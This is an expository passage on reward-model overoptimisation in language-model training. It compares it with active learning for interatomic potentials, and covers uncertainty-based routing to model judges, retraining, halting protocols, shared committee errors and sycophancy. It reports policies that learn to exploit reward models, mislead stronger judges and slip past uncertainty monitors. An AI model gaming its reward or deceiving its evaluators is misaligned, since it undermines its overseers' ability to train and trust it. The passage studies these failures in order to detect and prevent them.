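Xu and colleagues built a router that consults DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before it answers, whenever their reward model is uncertain. The reward model has 8 billion parameters and learned from only 6,766 comparisons, so policy training soon takes it beyond its data. For each prompt, the router works as follows:

1. The policy writes four responses, which form six pairs.
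2. The reward model reads each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. It outputs a reward difference and an uncertainty u, which is meant to grow with distance from the training data.
3. If u is no higher than a threshold, the router keeps the predicted difference.
4. If u is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 reads the pair and decides which response is better, or that they are tied. The software treats a win as a probability close to 1 and a tie as 50%, and converts these into reward differences with the Bradley-Terry formula.
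5. Each response's advantage is its average reward difference from the other three, and the policy update uses these advantages.

The reward model also divides its raw prediction by u, which is never below 1, so an uncertain pair has less influence even when the router does not send it to the judge.

A single verdict from the judge can change the update a lot. Suppose the reward model scores one response above the other three by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, which gives an advantage of 0.3. If the third pair goes to the judge instead, the response wins, and the software treats a win as a probability of 99%, that difference becomes 4.6 and the advantage rises to 1.7. A mistaken verdict would distort the update just as much.

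Xu and colleagues first tested the router on two standard sets of response pairs. They compared it with random routing, which sends the same number of pairs to the judge but picks them by chance. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Test set | Pairs sent to the judge | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
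| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |

The reward model alone scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench, and the judge alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%.

DeepSeek-R1 takes longer on uncertain pairs, which tend to be harder, so the same number of calls takes slightly more time with uncertainty routing than with random routing. Uncertainty routing was still more accurate when both took about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while random routing took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

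Most of the improvement on RM-Bench came from mathematics and code. The judge was right on 95.7% of the mathematics pairs and 87.8% of the code pairs, compared with 59.5% and 54.2% for the reward model. On the conversation pairs, the judge led by less, 76.8% to 67.1%. On RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, the judge was no better than the reward model, though it led by 12 points on the harder ones. The router therefore helps most in mathematics and code, where developers have the least need for a learned reward model because programs can often check the answers.

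Xu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts. On Arena-Hard, where a strong language model compares responses, the policy's win rate was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 29.8% when the router sent 18.3% of pairs to the judge, and 28.5% when random routing sent a similar share. On AlpacaEval 2.0, after a correction for length, the win rates were 25.4%, 26.5% and 26.0%, in the same order. The results on MT-Bench were less clear, because random routing of 6.4% of pairs did as well as the best uncertainty-based run. These gains are small and may partly reflect preferences that DeepSeek-R1 shares with the language models that grade all three benchmarks.

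The router resembles the phosphorus simulation that switches to DFT forces when its committee disagrees, but that simulation also adds the DFT results to its training data. Xu and colleagues use each verdict for one policy update and do not retrain the reward model on it, though they call such retraining a "natural extension". If the policy keeps writing the same kind of unfamiliar response, the router has to request a new verdict every time, whereas each DFT calculation in the lithium simulation made the next less likely.

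### Four rounds of labelling and retraining

Wolf and colleagues studied retraining, which the router leaves out. In each of four rounds, the latest policy, a 410-million-parameter language model, wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter gold model chose the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these choices and then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They collected labels on a fixed schedule rather than selecting uncertain cases, so their results don't cover detection.

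Retraining considerably reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences if policy training restarted from the original model each round. The gains diminished after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup the researchers tried.

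Pooling the preference data from all rounds worked best, partly because the pooled set was larger, with labels for 4,000 prompts by the last round instead of 1,000. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the total constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest data alone. Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data at this model size. It came closer with reward models of 160 million parameters.

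These models are tiny by current standards, and the KL penalty was very weak. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports a similar limit with a much larger policy (35 billion parameters) trained to reply to patients in counselling conversations. The researchers had a list of habits the policy had picked up by exploiting the reward model, such as asking several questions in one reply. They added about 15,000 pairs targeting these habits to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. The policy exploited the new one too, mostly in different ways. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, so it didn't show whether the new reward model was safer.

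That experiment is a somewhat unfair test of relabelling, because the added pairs contained no new human judgements. The software chose preferred responses that showed none of the listed habits and scored highly under the old reward model. The new model therefore inherited the old one's criteria for a good reply. Fresh labels from psychologists might have corrected more errors, including ones nobody had listed.

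### Restoring an earlier checkpoint

Retraining the reward model does not repair a policy that has already learned to exploit it. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for each new round of policy training: the original model, the policy from the previous round, and a blend of the two. Starting from the original model was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Blending did better than continuing on average, but it did not fix the runs that had overoptimised most.

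Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can make a response more probable only if the policy sometimes produces it. If 99.9% of a policy's responses to a prompt contain the exploit, about 98% of groups of 16 responses to that prompt will contain no alternative. Even a perfect reward model would have nothing better to reward in those groups.

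A halt therefore has to come early, and training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the exploit spread. The MLIP software restarts a simulation from the beginning after retraining. Restarting policy training loses more because it can waste days of computing, and Wolf and colleagues note that returning to the original model each time also limits how far the policy can improve. Restarting from a recent checkpoint is a compromise, but only if the policy had not already started to narrow by then.

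In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found that when a system updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of labels, training runs improve for a while and then collapse. Restoring a checkpoint from before the collapse avoided the damage, as did lowering the learning rate, but a third remedy, adding a small positive constant to the training signal, produced a better policy than either. The constant makes every sampled response slightly more probable than it would otherwise be. It does not correct the reward model, so these collapses probably came at least partly from the update rule. Monitoring the reward model's uncertainty might not detect that kind of failure, so developers would also need to monitor the quality of the policy's responses.

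### Choosing which responses to label

The system built by Asghari and colleagues is also the closest reward-modelling equivalent of the full simulation loop. A 9-billion-parameter policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. For each pair of responses, a committee of 100 small heads on the reward model predicts the probability that a person would prefer the first. For each prompt, the system sends the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across the heads for labelling. It then retrains the reward model on the 64 labels, updates the policy and repeats the process with the next 64 prompts.

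Each head is the sum of two networks. One has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the other. Where there are labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the fixed one, so the heads agree. Elsewhere the fixed network's random contribution remains, so the heads disagree. The uncertainty is computed on the difference between two rewards, so the undetermined constant in the rewards cancels.

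In one of their examples of the selection, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a preference between those two would add almost nothing to the reward model's training. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in substance.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched a conventional one that had used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project, but have not measured, a thousandfold saving at a million labels. Only part of the tenfold saving comes from using uncertainty, because the conventional system collected all its labels on outputs from the starting policy. A version that updated continuously but chose pairs at random also did much better than the conventional system, though less well than the one with uncertainty. A larger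 reward model, trained on real human choices, supplied the labels in place of people.

The loop has no halting threshold. It collects 64 labels per batch and continues whether or not any pair is unfamiliar. Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues come closer to a threshold in *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025). They score how far a response lies outside the training distribution, collect feedback on the outliers, and use it to refine both the policy and the reward model. They report improvements in both. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) extends selective labelling to training with checkable answers, with software choosing which problems to label as the policy learns.

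Other recent results are less favourable to labelling the most uncertain cases. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared several rules for choosing which two responses to label for each prompt. It used the labelled pairs both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a reward model. The table shows how much each benchmark score rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

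| Pair chosen for labelling | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |

For fine-tuning, choosing the most uncertain pair was worse than choosing at random. For reward models, choosing the most uncertain pair was slightly better, but the difference was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Pairs with a large plausible gap in quality worked best, and for fine-tuning they matched or beat the alternatives with as little as a sixth of the labels. Melikidze and colleagues explain that a clear winner gives a less noisy signal than two answers of similar quality.

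This result does not transfer directly to halting. A policy in the middle of training writes responses that are much more alike than those of 30 different models, so large gaps in quality are harder to find. A halting system also has to determine whether a new kind of response deserves its high score, which a benchmark of fixed responses does not measure. Still, the table is a reason to include some pairs that compare the new response with a clearly better or worse one.

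In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection while the policy was training. They used policies with up to 7 billion parameters and a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. Active selection hardly improved the win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. They suggest that the policy's own fresh responses are already informative, so a random sample of them is hard to improve on.

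The clearest exception, which matters for a safeguard, was a policy with 2 billion parameters that was prone to collapse. Its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random selection (standard deviation 15.9, because some runs failed badly), but did not fall with active selection. The benefit was much smaller for stronger models. The selection rule also relied on how unpredictable the policy's responses were and how far apart their implied rewards were, so the experiment provides little evidence about selection by a reward model's epistemic uncertainty.

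A reward model can also be uncertain about comparisons that make no difference to training. If it is uncertain which of two poor answers is worse, a label will not change what the policy learns to prefer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) develops a theory for directing labels to the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. For halting, the most relevant cases are uncertain responses with high scores, because training will make those more common. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement among reward models trained on different parts of the data to identify unfamiliar responses.

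### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol is a construction, and its thresholds are invented. It applies the two-threshold scheme from simulation to policy training with 512 responses per update. The software compares each response with a stored one that the starting policy wrote for the same prompt. It computes the reward difference and the epistemic uncertainty u of that difference, then treats the response as follows:

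| Uncertainty | What the software does | Share of responses at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Uses the score | 98% |
| Between the thresholds | Uses the score and queues the response for labelling | 1.9% |
| Above the upper threshold | Rejects the response, leaving it out of the update | 0.1% |

Developers would set the thresholds before training, on fresh responses from the starting policy, so that they produce the shares in the last column. The flagged share is the percentage of responses above the lower threshold. It begins at 2%, and training stops when its average over ten updates exceeds 10%. The developers then do the following:

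1. They obtain labels for the queued responses, a sample of the rejected ones and a random sample of the rest.
2. They retrain the reward model on these labels together with all the earlier ones.
3. They check its accuracy on ordinary and flagged responses separately, and set new thresholds.
4. They restore a policy checkpoint from before the flagged share began to rise, and resume training.

Sampling rejected responses departs from DP-GEN, which discards its most uncertain frames. A person can judge a strange response easily enough, and the label is useful because the policy wrote the response and may write more like it. The random sample is meant to catch errors the reward model makes with low uncertainty. Pooling old and new labels follows the result of Wolf and colleagues.

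Suppose the flagged share stays at 2% for 300 updates and then climbs steadily, so that its ten-update average crosses the 10% limit around update 385. By then the software has flagged about 5,700 responses. If the developers restore the checkpoint from update 300, they lose 85 updates, or 8.5% of a 1,000-update run. A higher limit would reduce needless stops, but it would give the policy more time to learn the exploit, and the developers would lose more work at each stop.

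The whole run of 1,000 updates makes 512,000 comparisons. If the software flags 5% of them on average, labelling every flagged case takes 25,600 verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 handled 200 requests a minute for Xu and colleagues, and at that rate the verdicts would take 128 minutes. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 853 hours, or about 21 working weeks. The counselling experiment also used 512 responses per update but ran for only 200 updates, so it would need 5,120 verdicts, or 171 hours of human work. Comparing responses with one another would take more work, because sixteen responses to each of 32 prompts form 3,840 pairs per update, 7.5 times as many as in the protocol.

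Developers would not have to label every flagged response, just as Hodapp and Shapeev's program does not run DFT on every saved configuration. If every comparison has equal weight, a Bayesian linear head's uncertainty depends on which pairs have labels, not on what the labels are. The software can therefore choose which pairs to label, for a whole batch at once, before it receives any labels.

However, preference labels are noisy, so the saving is smaller than with DFT. Suppose a thousand flagged responses all differ from their stored counterparts in the same, previously untested way, and u starts at 1. With the settings of the apology example, n labels reduce u to 1/√(1 + n), so bringing it down to 0.2 takes 24 labels. One DFT calculation would usually be enough for a thousand near-identical arrangements of atoms.

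### DFT, people and model judges

The protocol can be no more accurate than its reference. DFT gives practically the same answer every time, so repeating a calculation does not reduce the errors caused by its approximations. For silver iodide, the energy barrier from earlier DFT-based simulations was more than a fifth higher than the measured one. If DFT's approximations caused the difference, more DFT labels will not remove it. Simulation researchers accept this limit and use their loops only to keep the potential close to DFT.

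People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers, and expertise does not always help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* cites a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model responses, even though they shared a calibrated set of criteria. If each annotator has a 75% chance of choosing the better response and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five 90%. But five annotators cost five times as much as one, and voting does not correct a mistake that most of them make. When people want different things, there may be no correct answer.

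Model judges are cheaper and faster than people, but their mistakes are often systematic. If DeepSeek-R1 were wrong as often as it was on the two test sets, between 2,000 and 3,000 of its 25,600 verdicts would be wrong. The true number is probably higher, because flagged cases tend to be hard. *EvoRS* (2026) reviews evidence that model judges and reward models have systematic biases even on fixed responses, and concludes that researchers must test them on the responses the policy writes during training.

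A response can also mislead the judge that evaluates it, whereas no arrangement of atoms can change how DFT computes their energy. The response may contain a confident but false explanation, and a person with two minutes per comparison may well accept it. Once verdicts enter the reward, training favours whatever gets a favourable verdict. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that reasoning judges produced better policies than non-reasoning ones, the opposite of what Raychev and colleagues saw with small models judging stories. But with enough training, an 8-billion-parameter policy learned patterns that misled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

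Developers can limit the damage by having people check a sample of the model's verdicts, or by testing answers with a program where possible. Asghari and colleagues suggest that people could check a model's stated reasons for preferring a response, since many responses are becoming too complex to compare unaided. Such checks matter more here than in simulation because a wrong verdict also stops the software from flagging similar responses. In the Bayesian formula, a label reduces the uncertainty about similar responses by the same amount whether it is right or wrong. If a judge wrongly favors an exploit and the developers retrain on its verdicts, the reward model will give the exploit a high score with low uncertainty.

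## Where the analogy fails

A reward model can give an exploit a high score with low uncertainty even when no judge has made a mistake. The members of a committee may all make the same extrapolation error, or the labels may accurately record a preference that developers would not want to reinforce. Halting on uncertainty helps little in either case. Simulations have milder versions of both problems and some safeguards that reward models lack.

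### How both processes amplify small errors

The two processes are alike in that both amplify errors exponentially, through the factor exp(−E/kT) in a simulation and exp(r/τ) in the ideal KL-penalised policy. If a potential makes the energy of an arrangement 0.1 electronvolts too low at 300 kelvin, where kT is 0.0259 electronvolts, the simulation visits that arrangement about 48 times too often. If a reward model scores a response too high by 1 and τ is 0.1, the ideal policy favours that response about 22,000 times too strongly.

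Neither error is unusual. An error of a thousandth of an electronvolt per atom, always in the same direction, adds up to 0.1 electronvolts in a 100-atom system. A reward error of 1 turns an even choice between two responses into a predicted 73% preference for one of them.

The second factor is so much larger because developers choose τ and often make it small. Suppose the starting model writes a certain response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 1. That response makes up about 2% of the ideal policy's output at τ = 0.1 and more than 99% at τ = 0.05. Real training stops well short of the ideal policy, so these figures show only the direction in which training pushes the model.

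Relaxation resembles policy training more closely than an ordinary simulation does, because it moves the atoms to lower the predicted energy until that energy stops falling. Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, relaxed more than 150,000 crystals with nine published potentials. DFT had already relaxed these crystals, so any further fall in the predicted energy was an error that relaxation had found. Most of the potentials made the crystals look too stable, and relaxation made this worse, although over 90% of the structures were in the training data.

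The table shows the average error in formation energy, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, before and after the software moved the atoms. It groups the crystals by how much their symmetry allows the atoms to move.

| Potential | Little freedom | More freedom |
|---|---|---|
| ORB-MPtrj | 14 → 15 | 13 → 42 |
| CHGNet | 43 → 46 | 39 → 75 |
| MACE | 42 → 45 | 47 → 86 |

Nong and colleagues blame the way the potentials handle symmetry. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that a search with more coordinates to adjust has more ways to reach an error.

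A structure search generates many candidate structures and keeps the one with the lowest predicted energy, which is best-of-N sampling with the sign reversed. Suppose 1,000 candidates have the same true energy, and the potential's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.03 electronvolts per atom. The selected structure will look about 0.1 electronvolts per atom more stable than it is. But researchers can check every structure on the search's final short list with DFT, while a trained policy keeps writing new responses that nobody checks.

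### Why disagreement misses shared errors

A small calculation shows how much a committee can do about shared errors. Suppose each member's score for a response is the sum of the true reward, an error that all members share and an error of its own. All of these are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The software picks the response with the highest average score across the committee from 1,000 responses.

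The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. With five members, the variance of the average score is 1 + 0.25 + 1/5 = 1.45, so the winner scores about 3.24 × √1.45 = 3.90. Each component contributes in proportion to its variance, so the shared error adds about 3.90 × 0.25/1.45 = 0.67 to the winning score.

| Members | Winner's average score | True reward | Shared error | Members' own errors |
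|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 2.69 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 |

A larger committee averages out more of the errors specific to each member, so the selected responses are better. Their scores also contain slightly more of the error that all members share, because noise has less influence on the selection.

Disagreement among the members does not reveal their shared error, because that error raises every member's score by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. The members' individual errors are also higher than usual on the winning response, but if those errors are normally distributed, their spread does not depend on their average. The expected standard deviation among five members is therefore 0.94 on the winner, the same as on any other response. If developers subtracted a penalty for disagreement, they would reduce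 the shared error in the selected response only by reducing its true reward in the same proportion.

However, the true reward still rises in this example and would keep rising with more candidates. It would eventually fall back towards the average if the shared error had much heavier tails than the true reward, because the highest scores would then belong to responses with huge errors and ordinary quality. It would fall below the average only if the errors also favoured bad responses.

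*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a simple case of this kind. The starting model nearly always writes a good output, with a true reward of 0, but occasionally writes one of K bad outputs, which have a true reward of −1 and which the judge overrates. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, and the judge scores them 1 and the good output 0, its mean squared error on samples from the starting model is only 0.004. But the ideal policy writes a bad output 13% of the time at τ = 0.2 and 96% of the time at τ = 0.1.

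Labels on the starting model's outputs hardly help, because so few of those outputs are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that each label corrects the judge only on the output it is attached to. With K = 100 and τ = 0.1, their theorem implies that even after 71,000 labels, the policy has a 95% chance of still writing bad outputs at least 72% of the time. A real reward model would generalise from its labels and need fewer.

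Their remedy, envelope sampling, does not rely on disagreement. Developers first train a policy against the uncorrected judge, then collect labels on that policy's outputs, with extra weight on the rarer ones. They revise the judge and restart training from the original model. In the same example, about 1,500 labels are enough to correct every bad output with 95% confidence. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with these samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with ordinary samples did not. Simulation researchers do something similar when they let a run follow a faulty potential and label the configurations it reaches. The theory behind envelope sampling assumes that the true reward is not too far from the judge's score, which developers usually cannot verify.

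Potentials have shared errors too. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) found that three widely used potentials all underpredicted energies and forces at surfaces, at defects and along the paths of moving ions, so a committee of the three would tend to agree on the wrong answer. The researchers traced the error to training data that came mostly from near equilibrium. Nong and colleagues doubt this, because a potential trained on many distorted structures still underpredicted energies. The error was so systematic that adding one data point corrected it effectively. A single label could not correct a reward model in this way, because human preferences are too noisy.

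### Committees that differ in pretraining

*Helping or Herding?* describes an experiment on shared errors in reward models. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. Fine-tuning each model five times gave 25 reward models per task and size, which were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

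The researchers then compared two kinds of five-model committee: those whose members had different pretraining and those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling on the summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the selected summary higher than the starting policy's 90% of the time with varied pretraining, 87.3% with varied fine-tuning and 85.3% with a single reward model. During reinforcement learning, the larger model's score sometimes fell while the proxy reward rose. This happened most with single reward models and least with varied pretraining.

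Neither kind of committee removed the exploits its members shared. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the committee and with each of three members used alone. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the source. Policies trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong.

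The researchers explain that committees estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way. They recommend detectors that measure distance from the training data. Such a detector should flag a summary twice as long as any in the data. It might not flag the lists, because about one training response in twelve was a list. Each list was familiar, and only the frequency of lists had changed. Developers can detect such a change only by monitoring many responses together.

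These models are old and small, but later work supports the case for varied pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference appeared even when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical. Disagreement within a mixed committee would therefore reveal a bias that all members of a single-family committee would share.

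Mixing models from different developers does not make their errors independent, though. In the calculation above, the errors of two members have a correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average of 0.21 among ten judges based on five open-weight language models, although theirs is a correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts. By the usual formula, n judges with an average correlation ρ provide as much information as

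n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges are therefore worth about 3.5, and an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1/ρ, or 4.8.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three developers and were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge.

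The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed group's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models above. Weaker judges may therefore be more useful for flagging doubtful cases than for deciding them.

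Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety can bring so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both models have an error rate of 20%, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving one model's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces the shared rate to 6.3%. Gorbett and colleagues found this fall in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one and read their judgements from their internal activations. The rate of shared errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the activations, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

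### Conservative training and later reward hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (June 2026) reported that a policy that starts close to familiar behaviour is less safe to train, the opposite of what would be expected if reward models fail far from their training data. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter policy directly on preference data, using three strengths of the constraint that keeps it close to its starting model. They then trained each version against a committee of three reward models on school mathematics problems, and treated the proportion of correct answers as the true reward.

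Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the amounts by which the proxy reward exceeded the true reward during training, after dividing each by its starting value. The damage was 31.1 with the weakest constraint, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. They conclude that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse.

The evidence for this is weak. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. For most of the training, the true reward was ahead of the proxy on this measure, whereas reward hacking would put the proxy ahead. With the weakest constraint, the difference between proxy and true reward reached about minus three million, probably because the formula divides by a starting value close to zero. It would give about this number if the policy solved no problems at the first measurement and roughly a third of them later. In that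 case, the policy with the weakest constraint had improved a great deal, but the damage measure does not count improvements.

The measurements also contradict part of the proposed explanation. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong constraint narrows the policy's range of responses and pushes them outside the reward models' training data. But the range was almost the same in all three versions, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the training data. Disagreement within the committee did increase with the strength of the constraint, from 1.80 to 2.09. The researchers did not use this disagreement to penalise responses or halt training, so the experiment does not test either safeguard.

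Results that favour caution come from methods that keep the policy near the reward model's data instead of near the starting policy. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy fell 15.6 percentage points from its peak without Yu and colleagues' penalty on unfamiliar responses, and 7.5 points with it. They also prove, for a simplified linear model, that the gap between the penalised choice and the best candidate becomes negligible relative to the best reward as N grows. Dai and colleagues steer the policy away from tokens that the reward model's training data does not support. They prove that the policy improves steadily within the supported region, assuming that the reward model is reliable there.

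### Errors that the labels teach

A reward model can be wrong about familiar responses if it learned the error from its labels. Suppose that when a user states a mistaken belief, annotators choose agreement over correction 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices scores agreement higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting model agrees in 20% of its responses, the ideal policy at τ = 0.1 agrees in 94%.

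No measure of epistemic uncertainty will flag these responses. More labels of the same kind reduce the uncertainty but leave the advantage at 0.41, because the reward model correctly predicts what annotators choose. Checking whether annotators agree may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators who work under the same conditions may acquire the same bias.

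Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training increases agreement with false beliefs exactly when agreeing responses are more common among responses with a high weight exp(r/τ). They tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the endorsing responses had the higher average score. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

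These tests measured bias in trained reward models, not in the labels used to train them. The link between this bias and annotators rests on the theory and on an earlier analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views.

The best reply is to correct the reward directly, as Shapira and colleagues do by subtracting λA, where A is 1 if the response endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. They derive the smallest λ that keeps agreement from rising above its original level. In the example, this λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the advantage. However, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

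*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes such corrections easier by building the reward from a list of explicit criteria. One reward model gave positive weight to flattery, although it was trained on preferences guided by a written constitution that discourages flattery. Because flattery was on the list, the researchers could see this weight and change it. Penalising flattery made three language models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on kinds of text not included in training. A bias missing from the list is harder to correct this way, though the reward model is also less able to learn it.

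Flawed training data can make potentials inaccurate too. Nong and colleagues suspect that the potential eqV2 overpredicts some energies because many of the DFT calculations in its training data used coarse settings and ended before the atoms had settled. Researchers can repeat such calculations with finer settings, but they have no equivalent setting to adjust when annotators prefer agreement.

### Neighbourhoods and whole responses

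A typical potential adds up the energies of small neighbourhoods of atoms, so a large structure can be new as a whole and still consist entirely of familiar parts. The reward for a response is not a sum over its parts. Two familiar paragraphs can contradict each other, and one wrong step can invalidate an otherwise correct proof. A reward model may therefore misjudge a response even if every sentence in it resembles the training data.

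Locality also lets researchers label only the region around the unfamiliar atoms. A reward model, however, usually gives one score at the end of a response, so an annotator has to read the whole response to find which part led to the score.

Step-level scoring is the best reply, because a reward model can score each step of an argument in light of all the earlier ones and so still detect a contradiction between distant parts. Among the methods that look for unfamiliar inputs, the token-level detector of Dai and colleagues comes closest to this. It judges each token in the context of the preceding text, so it can flag common words in an unusual place. But it tests only whether the text could plausibly have continued that way in the training data, so it can miss wrong steps, which often look plausible.

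Developers would then have to combine many local uncertainties into one decision, which is difficult even in simulation. *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee et al., 2026) compared the two usual methods, taking the average over all atoms and taking the maximum, on crystals and liquids of different sizes. A missing atom in a large crystal barely changed the average. The maximum is sensitive to single atoms, but it rose with system size even in perfect crystals, because larger systems contain more rare arrangements. Large perfect crystals eventually looked as uncertain as small defective ones.

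The high uncertainty in large crystals was warranted, because the most uncertain atoms did have unfamiliar surroundings and large force errors. But when Lortaraprasert and colleagues labelled perfect crystals of 500 atoms and added them to the training data, the maximum uncertainty fell by only about 0.0001 in their units. Adding small crystals with a missing atom reduced the maximum uncertainty on defective crystals by about 0.01. They suggest that the large crystals helped so little because training minimises the average error over all atoms, and a few badly predicted atoms in a large crystal barely change that average.

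The same trade-off would affect long responses. If one sentence in fifty has an uncertainty of 5 and the others have 1, the average is only 1.08. Using the maximum instead makes false alarms more likely in longer responses. If each token has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the software wrongly flags 1% of responses with 100 tokens and 18% of those with 2,000. Responses often get longer as a policy is trained, so the flagged share could rise for that reason alone. Developers could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for different lengths.

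### Physical alarms and automatic checks

Simulation software can also detect failures without estimating uncertainty. In the lithium tests, for example, checking the minimum distance of 1.5 ångströms between atoms takes almost no computing time, because the program already calculates the distances between neighbouring atoms. The check also needs no training data, so it catches two overlapping atoms even if every member of a committee wrongly predicts a low energy for them. The software can also check the total energy, which should stay constant in an isolated system.

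Some potentials allow a further test based on physics. ORB can predict forces directly or calculate them from the slope of its predicted energy. The two results should be identical, so a difference between them shows that at least one is wrong. Lortaraprasert and colleagues found that this difference behaved much like committee disagreement as the system grew, and measuring it requires only one model.

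Physical alarms detect only gross failures. A simulation that settles into a false energy minimum can still keep its atoms at reasonable distances and conserve energy.

No distance or conserved quantity separates good responses from bad ones, but programs can check some of a response's properties. They can run code, compare a numerical answer with the correct one or test whether a cited source exists. They can also count features across many responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, a simple count would have shown lists rising from 8% of answers to about half while the committee's members agreed. But the researchers chose what to count after looking at the policies' outputs, and developers would have to choose beforehand.

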